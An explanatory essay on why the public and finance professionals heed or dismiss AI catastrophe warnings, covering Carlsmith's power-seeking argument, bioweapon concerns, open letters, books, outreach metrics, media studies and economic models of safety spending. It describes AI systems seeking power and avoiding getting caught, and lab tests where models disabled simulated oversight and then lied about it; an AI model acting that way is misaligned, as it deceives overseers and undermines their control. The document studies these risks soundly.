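# Why the Public and Financial Professionals Take AI Catastrophe Warnings Seriously, or Do Not

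## What the catastrophe arguments claim, and who hears them

A catastrophe argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill a large share of humanity or permanently take control from it. People raised this worry before the technology existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped found computing, were among them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired that review of the evidence, and more than 100 experts guided it. Open letters in 2023 brought the argument to a mass audience. Most of the people who now have to judge it are voters, savers, fund managers and bank supervisors, who cannot test it themselves.

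### Machines that pursue goals

The central argument is that companies will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, which researchers call agents, but will fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare. According to this argument, the systems will become more capable than people and use that advantage to achieve their goals, and humans will lose control of the future or die.

The least obvious step in the argument is from having a goal to seeking power. The usual reason, given in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), is that money, computers and influence help with almost any objective. A system that plans well therefore has reason to acquire them, and to resist people who would take them away, whatever its goal. It would not need to hate humans to do this. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, contrasts this with a nuclear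 accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

He then splits the argument into six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and puts a probability on each, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that beat the best humans at tasks conferring power (science, strategy, persuasion), that make plans, and that understand what power would do for them: 65%.
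2. There are strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do so but look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

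Multiplying the first three probabilities gives about 21%. Carlsmith's total was about 5%, so the last three must multiply to roughly 25%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He asks readers to treat the figures as very tentative, and they are mainly useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who now treats the first premise as certain, and changes nothing else, would raise the 5% total to about 8%. To get close to zero, a sceptic has to be nearly sure that one premise is false or doubt several at once.

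In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask instead how humanity might survive. They find four main ways: the science proves too hard, governments ban the research, powerful systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Each has its difficulty. A ban, for example, needs agreement among rivals who all gain by breaking it. The three philosophers acknowledge that their framing shifts the burden of proof to the sceptic. This can mislead, because a listener asked to defend four survival stories may forget that the case for catastrophe also depends on a story about how events unfold. Carlsmith, by contrast, says his own catastrophe scenario strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of this type are generally wrong.

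AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has listed ten arguments for existential risk from AI, along with objections to them. It has also surveyed people to find out how such arguments affect them.

| Argument | What it claims | One objection |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems with the wrong goals come to control the future | Corporations also pursue goals with great competence; why are they not an existential risk? |
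| Second species | Humans dominate animals through superior abilities, so superior AI will dominate humans | Elephants are far cleverer than beetles and have not dominated them |
| Loss of control via inferiority | AI decides better, so people hand it most decisions | People already own software far better than they are, and keep their power |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for human choice | AI may also speed up human participation |
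| Human non-alignment | AI lets some people impose a future that others find catastrophic | The same holds for anything that empowers people |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up dangerous technologies and widens access to them | Technologies deadly enough for extinction may not be feasible soon |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand how their systems work inside, so powerful ones may do great harm | People have long used biological products without understanding them |
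| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that can harm everyone | Its effect on competition is unclear |
| Large impacts | Very large changes bring large risks | Electricity has large impacts too |
| Expert opinion | The median member of several expert groups gives 0.4% to 5% to extinction or similar disempowerment | No such group has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead |

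AI Impacts points out that several rows describe the same scenario using different concepts. A reader who finds all ten arguments plausible therefore does not have ten independent pieces of evidence.

The evidence for Carlsmith's first premise has changed the most. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents at the end of 2025 could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. The report judged that the systems available then lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but its evidence stops in December 2025, so that judgement applies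 to an earlier generation of systems.

### People who use AI to make weapons

The other main argument, in the "catastrophic tools" row of the table, is that some technologies could kill on a vast scale, AI makes them quicker to develop and easier to obtain, and sooner or later somebody will use one. The standard example is an engineered virus. This argument does not depend on AI having aims of its own.

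The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. It is less clear how much AI would help an actual attacker. Early experiments found little or no difference between people who had AI and people who had only the internet, but a later one found that AI helped substantially. Such experiments use harmless substitute tasks because a realistic test might break the law or violate a weapons treaty.

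In August 2026, scientists announced that they had used AI to create viruses that had never existed in nature, according to Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a New York Times analysis. Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, reported that research was outpacing regulation. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, called for layers of defence before anyone demonstrates that AI-enabled bioweapons work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

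Biologists see this differently. Drew Endy of Stanford University, whom Enikos quotes, thinks today's chatbots add fairly little to the danger and is more concerned about models trained directly on biological data. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, takes a middle position. The researcher argues that AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses so that they target humans or evade drugs. But it cannot invent a virus from nothing or manufacture one without the usual laboratory supplies, so the near-term threat resembles that of natural pandemics. The step from a terrible outbreak to extinction has the least evidence behind it, and a person can accept this account, and be frightened by it, without believing that AI will end humanity.

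### What the numbers measure

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as a risk of premature extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential. This includes the risk that everyone survives but lives under a bad order that can never be changed. A virus that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

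Even specialists use "loss of control" to mean different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Cappelen and colleagues use it for AI systems that hold political control over people who may still run their private lives, and they don't count that outcome as an existential risk.

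All this matters for p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and their online circles, and it doesn't specify which disaster or by when. Carlsmith's 5% covered only one route to disaster, AI systems that seek power, and only up to 2070. The essay *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a reply to a book that treats doom as nearly certain, gives 2.6% to misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and about 8% to AI bringing about extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Readers who ask for its p(doom) will get the 2.6%. An Arabic news report, Alsumaria's *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي*, describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers put a 12% chance on dangerous AI capabilities leading to a "catastrophic"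 outcome by 2030. That is higher than Carlsmith's figure, but "catastrophic" there means over a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause that much damage without killing anyone.

Different deadlines distort comparisons just as badly. If the yearly chance of disaster never changed, a 10% risk per decade would add up to about 65% over a century, while a 10% risk over a century would mean only about 1% in the next ten years. Hardly anyone thinks it is constant, but the calculation shows how far apart two people can be when both say "ten per cent".

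Warnings of AI catastrophe compete with other concerns for attention. Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as job loss, bias, fraud or damage to children. Some critics say that talk of extinction diverts attention from them. Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about. It differs from worry, because someone may sincerely tell a pollster that AI could end humanity and still vote based on food prices.

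### Two audiences and three routes to belief

The general public encounters AI mainly as a product. People can see what a chatbot gets right, and some immediate harms affect them or their families. But they cannot examine an unreleased model or find out what its safety tests missed. Developers have reasons to withhold such information, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that test results do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use.

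People in finance (fund managers, analysts, bankers, insurers and the officials who supervise them) can check somewhat more. Two of Carlsmith's premises are partly about money: whether powerful systems are affordable, and whether anyone has a strong incentive to build them. An analyst who reads company accounts and follows spending on data centres is well placed to judge both. People in finance are also used to thinking about tail risks, which are unlikely but very large losses. But they know no more than the general public about whether engineers can control a system's goals. They also usually price tail risks using past losses, and there are none for human extinction. Many of them own shares in the companies concerned, so they follow those companies closely but also have a reason to hope the warnings are wrong.

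Better access to the facts would help either group less than one might expect, judging by *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). The study used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show, had said about AI, and paired optimists with pessimists to find where their reasoning first diverged. On existential risk, about 40% of these root disagreements were about cause and effect, and 26% were about forecasts. Only 19% were about present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. For example, Yann LeCun, a prominent optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a prominent pessimist, agree on the current state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They differ on whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and on whether humanity could recover from a failure. One podcast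 is a narrow sample, and software did the sorting, but the result fits the structure of the argument, in which the facts an outsider can look up are mostly ones the experts do not dispute.

People who cannot check a claim may still come to believe it, and there are three routes by which they might.

One is to follow the argument, accepting each premise and then the conclusion. This is demanding. The typical chain of reasoning that Koçak and colleagues extracted had five premises, and for 76% of the conclusions the speaker had left at least one premise unsaid. A listener may fill the gap with a different premise from the one the speaker meant, or notice only that something is missing.

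A listener can also judge a warning by whether they trust the person who makes it. They may reason that people who build AI know more about it and are unlikely to warn against their own product without reason. That trust depends partly on motive. According to War on the Rocks, the public has taken insiders' warnings as anything from foresight to a marketing stunt. It also depends on independence. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

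The last route is to see AI do something alarming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Such an episode can make an impression on people who haven't followed a chain of premises, but they still have to interpret it, and a sceptic can answer that the models only did as they were told. People also disagree about whether an absence of such episodes should be reassuring. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, expects that if progress is gradual, people will notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic. Carlsmith is less sure, because a system clever enough to see that power is useful may also be clever enough to see why it should avoid getting caught. He adds that people can notice a danger and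 carry on regardless, as with the greenhouse effect, which scientists first calculated in 1896.

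## How the arguments travel: letters, books, scenarios, video and news

Before 2023, arguments about AI catastrophe circulated mainly in technical papers, a few books and specialist blogs. Campaigners have since put them into open letters, a bestseller, online videos and a chatbot, and journalists have repeated, questioned or mocked them for much larger audiences. Most figures on these efforts measure reach, the number of people who come across a message. Fewer measure attention, which is how long people stay with a message or how much discussion it gets. Hardly any measure persuasion, a change in what people believe or do.

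### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance.

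The letter presented its worries as four questions, two about machine-made propaganda and the automation of jobs, and two about the loss of control over civilisation and nonhuman minds that might replace people. Someone worried only about jobs could sign it in good conscience, so the number of signatures does not show how many people accepted the catastrophe argument.

When Fortune (2023) covered the letter a week later, just over 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 30,000. In 2025 the institute published another statement, calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely. That statement has about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the letter. But people who sign statements online have usually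 looked for them or followed a link from someone they trust, and a better-run campaign would raise the count even if no more people believed the warnings.

The pause letter got attention, some of it hostile. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe how researchers who work on immediate harms objected that the letter favoured speculative dangers over damage the industry was already doing. Many newspaper readers will therefore have met the letter's argument alongside a dispute about whether it deserved attention.

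The second letter, from a non-profit called the Center for AI Safety, followed on 30 May 2023. It was a single 22-word sentence placing "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It contained no supporting argument, probability estimate or policy proposal, so readers could judge it only by who had signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta had signed. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, which made the list harder to dismiss than an open petition.

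A list headed by company bosses raised suspicion, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline that same day whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion persists in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), which compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s. The cigarette makers held off regulators by demanding more research, and Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do it by filling the debate with possible future dangers.

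The laboratories did not pause. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, the Future of Life Institute's review of the letter's first year, concedes that they had, if anything, sped up. The review also lists government actions that followed the letter: President Biden's executive order, which directed developers to share safety test results; the first global AI Safety Summit, in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration; and the European Union's AI Act. It's hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT had already given politicians a reason to think about AI. President Trump later rescinded Biden's order.

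The one-sentence statement had a clearer effect on what politicians said. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) cites a speech to the European Parliament that echoed the statement's warning of extinction. Any effect on the public is harder to show. The press release itself mentions a recent poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, so the statement cannot have caused their belief.

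In *Effective AI Outreach*, a call for a mass movement on AI safety, Wilson complains that major media had mostly stopped covering existential risk within a couple of years. Wilson's example is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Journalists covered it mainly as a fight over who ran the company.

### A book and a scenario

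*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, gives the reasons that the one-sentence statement left out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the technical problem for about two decades before it turned to warning of the danger. The book is short, at about 60,000 words, and Soares says in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that they meant it for a broad audience.

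The book makes the same basic case as Carlsmith about capable machines with the wrong goals, but concentrates on why the goals would be wrong. Developers grow a modern AI system through training rather than designing it part by part, so they cannot choose exactly what goals it ends up with. Carlsmith gave each step of his argument a probability, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They conclude that the only safe course is not to build it.

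The certainty of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes for a good title but gives sceptics more to attack. In her Asterisk review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier points out that roughly the first two thirds of the book retell a story that the authors' circle had worked out on blogs by 2008. Many researchers have entered the field since then, and plenty of them reject parts of that story but still worry about AI. A reader who finds the book overconfident has therefore not refuted the more moderate versions of the argument.

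Most of what is known about the book's reach comes from its supporters. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reports that the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction list and that interviews with the authors, on programmes such as *The Ezra Klein Show*, drew millions of views. A bestseller ranking does not show how many copies were sold, but the interviews probably reached more people than the book did. Its endorsers ranged from the actor Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whose endorsement should matter to people in finance.

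MIRI reports that journalists now routinely mention the possibility of rogue superintelligence and that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. It adds that it is too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. That caution seems right, because politicians who found the book absurd had less reason to tell its authors. MIRI was still hoping to hire someone to measure which arguments work. Producing and promoting the book cost MIRI far more than it earned, which is to be expected if the purpose was to warn people.

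Other books have followed, including *Obsolete* (2026), on the race to build AI that could replace people. *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!* reports that retailers had already run out of copies, which may reflect strong demand or a small first printing. The announcement also invites readers to join a national walkout against AI on 20 October. Turnout would be better evidence of persuasion than book sales, since taking part means giving up a day's work.

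*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published online in April 2025, presents the argument as a story. It follows a fictional AI company month by month as its systems take over AI research, improve faster than anyone can check them and develop goals of their own. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and humanity dies, and one in which people slow down and keep control. The story helps readers who cannot picture how software could defeat a civilisation. But readers can easily overlook that each added detail makes the whole forecast less likely to come true, even as it makes the events easier to imagine. Carlsmith had the same misgiving about his own catastrophe scenario.

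El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, finds the same chain of events in the book and the scenario: explosive self-improvement by AI, then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with human survival. He argues that nobody had observed any of these by late 2025, sixty years after I. J. Good first described the explosion, and that talk of extinction distracts from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He describes both works as predicting near-certain doom, which fits the book better than the scenario, since the scenario has two endings. The first link in the chain also looks less speculative than it did when he wrote, now that AI helps to build its successors. But he is right that a vivid scenario is not evidence that the events will happen.

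### Video, film and chatbots

Online video is the one channel for which anyone has published a systematic estimate of cost. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, borrowed the idea from GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. They began with viewer-minutes, multiplying each video's views by its length and by the share of it that people typically watch. Where creators did not supply their own data, they generally assumed a third. They then multiplied the result by three weights:

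- **Audience:** 1 for an average human being, and more for people with influence or at a turning point in their careers.
- **Fidelity:** how well a minute of the video gets an important message across, compared with a minute by Robert Miles, a long-established maker of AI safety videos.
- **Alignment:** from 1, for exactly the message the funder wants to spread, down to −1 for its opposite.

Finally, they divided by cost, counting the creators' unpaid time as an expense and subtracting any advertising income. Good channels produced around 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. For comparison, a dollar spent promoting an existing video on YouTube buys about 8 minutes, and a dollar spent paying people the world's average hourly income to watch buys 10. Videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than long podcasts or very short clips.

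The comparison favors the channels because weights were applied to their figures but not to the 8 and the 10. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that Miles's videos had earned 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about a million dollars, or 32 per dollar, four times the figure for advertising. But they also gave his audience a weight of 12, partly because everyone they asked named him first and a few people said they worked in AI safety because of him. That weight raises the figure to nearly 380. Only the weights account for persuasion, and they are guesses, which Abramovitch and Chen invite readers to replace with their own in the study's spreadsheet.

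Even the measured part is uncertain. One creator replied that the study had his viewing figures wrong by a factor of ten and his costs wrong as well, and that his short videos should have scored 389, not 18. Abramovitch defended the cost estimate. The same creator said that people watched only 12% of his most popular podcasts on average, about a third of the share the study assumed, and that some channels had bought part of their audience through advertising. Total views can also mislead. The channel Rational Animations had the most views of any in the study but ranked eighth per dollar, having spent about 4.4 million dollars. By contrast, the channel AI in Context spent about 126,000 dollars, including staff time, on a single video retelling *AI 2027*.

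A deeper weakness is that a minute of viewing counts the same whether it changes someone's mind, bores them or confirms what they already thought. A fan who watches every video adds more minutes than a newcomer who watches one and is convinced. Films have the same problem. One 27-minute short film about AI risk drew about 507,000 views, or about 4.6 million viewer-minutes if people watched a third of it on average, but nobody knows how many viewers it left more worried.

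Wilson tested how a few minutes of reading affects people's views on AI risk. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts: a summary of expert concern, an explanation of why AI might pursue goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story in which people gradually lose control. Reading the text and answering the questions took three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The story scored highest, but the differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance.

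Wilson concludes that outreach works, and it may, but this pilot can't show that. It had no comparison group that read something else, and twenty of the participants were his friends and family. When he asked people whether the text had changed their concern, he offered three degrees of "more" and only one of "less". People who have just read a warning can also tell which answer the questioner hopes for. He did not follow up to see whether the concern lasted.

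Unlike the other formats, a chatbot can answer a particular person's doubts. Campaigners have built one that invites visitors to type in a reason for thinking AI will not kill everyone, then argues with it. The developers ask users to rate from 0 to 10 how far the conversation changed their minds. The ratings are hard to interpret because at least one person who gave a zero was already convinced, and people who leave a rating may differ from those who do not. One tester also caught the chatbot inventing a survey figure and linking to pages that did not exist. Its developers replied that, elsewhere in the same exchange, it had correctly explained that most machine-learning researchers do not think extinction is more likely than not. A visitor who could not check the claims would not know which answer to trust.

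### What readers of the news see

People who don't read the letters or books get their version of the argument from journalists. In 2023 some critics thought this version was mostly science fiction. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of communication at Northwestern University, calling it the "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding. He and two colleagues later counted how often news coverage mentioned extinction and found that it did so rather rarely.

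*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used a language model to identify the 16,312 that reported some harm or risk and to sort the harms by type. Existential risks, which included human extinction, loss of control and AI working against human interests, appeared in 7.24% of those articles. Societal risks, such as job loss and political deception, appeared in about half, and legal risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, in about a third. Articles mentioning existential risks made up less than 3% of all those collected.

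These figures are approximate. For some categories, more than a third of the model's labels did not match the human coders'. The researchers could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they identified, largely because of paywalls, so the sample probably excludes much of the financial press. Readers of the *Financial Times* or Bloomberg may have seen a different mix.

Political leaning made some difference. Across the 27 countries, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of harm-reporting articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, found that when right-leaning American outlets covered the failings of AI systems, they tended to write about dangerous capabilities and the end of humanity, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable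 chatbots with safeguards that users could easily break. The researchers support this contrast with examples rather than counts, so it is best taken as a tendency.

General alarm is much more common in news coverage than talk of extinction. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found danger-related language in 37.7% of articles before ChatGPT's release and 44.8% afterwards. Warnings in particular became more frequent, as did references to unspecified "AI risks". A regular reader could therefore become uneasy about AI, and say so in a poll, without ever encountering an argument that it could cause a catastrophe.

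North American news about AI is the gloomiest, partly because North American journalists write more negatively in general. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to extract the moral of AI stories from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories were about 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for how negative each article was overall. North American journalists wrote less negatively about AI than about other subjects. Of their AI articles, 33% were negative, compared with 41% of the rest. Stories about AI in finance and semiconductors were generally among the more positive, so someone who reads mainly business news would see a milder picture than someone who follows politics.

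Other research finds journalists too close to the industry. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes work from 2018 which found that nearly 60% of British articles on AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A later study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023, in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, found more doubt and tension in the reporting, along with a recurring assumption that AI's advance is inevitable. A reader who accepts that assumption may believe that AI is dangerous and still see no point in acting.

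All of these counts stop in 2024 or earlier, and coverage changed sharply in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. The public-radio programme On the Media called the debate "feverish" in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026). Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses the American press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. He is right that this was false, but Carlsmith makes neither claim in his argument, which requires systems that plan and does not involve consciousness. Readers who recognised the press version as false may have thought they were rejecting the researchers' argument. Writing in the same week, Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained more mildly that the coverage left people short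 of answers.

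## The reasoning for and against heeding a small chance of catastrophe

People who manage risk for a living often begin by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. A fire that has a one-in-500 chance each year of destroying a $400,000 house costs the owner $800 a year on average. The owner can sensibly pay a little more than that for insurance, even though the house will probably never burn down. By the same reasoning, a person can take a catastrophe argument seriously while thinking it is probably wrong. Campaigners then only need to persuade a listener that the chance is not negligible. People in finance know this reasoning well, and the hedge-fund manager Paul Tudor Jones has spoken about AI in similar terms.

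### Risks that add up and losses that end the game

A small annual risk can become a large one over time. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for twenty years is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82%. The chance of catastrophe within twenty years is therefore about 18%, and within forty years it is about 33%. This calculation applies only if people face the danger again each year, as they might with the risk that somebody uses AI to make a weapon. It does not apply to accounts in which the danger comes only once, when companies first build systems more capable than people.

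Some losses also leave a person with no way to recover. Suppose 1,000 people each start with $100 and bet all their money every round, with a 95% chance of gaining 10% and a 5% chance of losing everything. The average return is a gain of 4.5% a round, because 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045. The table shows the expected results.

| Rounds played | Players with money left | What each of them has | Average over all 1,000 |
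|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 | 599 | $259 | $155 |
| 50 | 77 | $11,739 | $903 |
| 100 | 6 | about $1.4 million | about $8,200 |

After 100 rounds the average has risen 82-fold, but 994 of the 1,000 players are broke. An investor who owned a small share of every player's winnings would do very well, but a player with only one stake would almost certainly lose it. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, distinguish between many people gambling side by side and one person playing successive rounds. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) judges a gamble by whether a player's wealth would grow over time. The bet in the table fails that test however large the winnings are, because a single loss ends the growth for good.

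Humanity is like the single player, because no other civilisation could make up for its loss. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) therefore distinguishes local, recoverable harm from irreversible ruin that spreads through a whole system. It accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm but advises avoiding ruin whatever the benefits of taking the risk, even when evidence is scarce because the disaster has not had time to occur.

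Nobody could follow that advice literally. People who drive to work accept a small chance of death on each of thousands of trips. If the chance of losing everything in the bet were one in ten million instead of one in twenty, all 1,000 players would almost certainly still have their money after 100 rounds. The ruin argument is a good reason to distrust average returns, but it does not establish how small the chance of ruin must be for people to accept it.

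### "Big bang, low bar"

In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and suggested that these stories help technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Their main complaint was that such talk distracts from present harms, a claim that researchers have since tested by experiment. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, made fun of AI "doomsters" but sided with them this time, because the editors had dismissed the risk without engaging with it.

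The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, first replied that July with a colleague in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), then more fully in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks well-qualified people overlook this partly because they have no slogan for it like "correlation is not causation", and he offers "big bang, low bar" as one.

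The slogan rests on the idea that the evidence people should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Emergency-room doctors investigate many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is worse. Criminal courts make the opposite choice, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. With extinction, wrongly dismissing the danger would be far worse than wrongly worrying about it, so Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the concern aside. They would have to show that their chance of being wrong is extremely small, not just that they are probably right.

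Price uses commercial aviation to suggest how small the risk should be. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million ends in a serious accident. He treats that as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could wipe out the species. His cautionary example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after cold weather stiffened the seals in its booster rockets. NASA's managers had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the real figure nearer one in 100.

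Price is right about the editorial, whose writers gave no grounds for thinking the risk small enough to ignore. But his principle is about when to pay attention to a danger, and someone who investigates one carefully may still conclude that it is slight. The aviation standard is also hard to apply to AI. Aviation accidents can be counted over millions of flights, but nobody has a comparable count for AI, so nobody could show that even a perfectly safe system meets the standard.

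### How much safety is worth buying

Economists have tried to estimate how much precautions are worth. Charles Jones of Stanford University starts with the value that US government agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, however, Jones (2025) allows for the possibility that money will not remove the risk. His main case has a 1% chance of extinction that arrives once, after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's national output would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output on safety every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison,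 he estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

The calculation counts only people alive today. Including one future generation of the same size raises the figure to 29.5%. These numbers also reached investors through *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, a Klement on Investing newsletter that compared the cost with American defence spending.

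Optimal spending depends heavily on the assumptions. It is 8.3% of output if the risk is 0.5%, but zero if the risk is 0.1%, because even the first dollar would then add too little safety to be worth spending. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying his other guesses. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes, so a person who thinks AI is dangerous but doubts that anyone knows how to make it safer could reasonably oppose a large budget.

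Whether to build the technology at all is a separate question. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) and *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) both compare a world where AI brings very fast growth and some chance of extinction with a safer world that grows slowly. In both, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. If the number is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, however rich people already are, so vast wealth can justify a very large risk of extinction. If it is above 1, satisfaction has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount to weigh against the loss of everything.

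In Jones's simplest model, a society with risk aversion of 1 should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption, but only about a 4% chance if its risk aversion is 2. He calls the yearly risks he assumed in this model "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works.

Growiec and Prettner calculate a stricter limit. They assume that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, that people discount future welfare at 3% a year, and that risk aversion is 1.5, which they consider realistic. Under these assumptions, a planner acting for humanity should build the technology only if the one-off chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The limit would be 45% with risk aversion of 1, and about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2.

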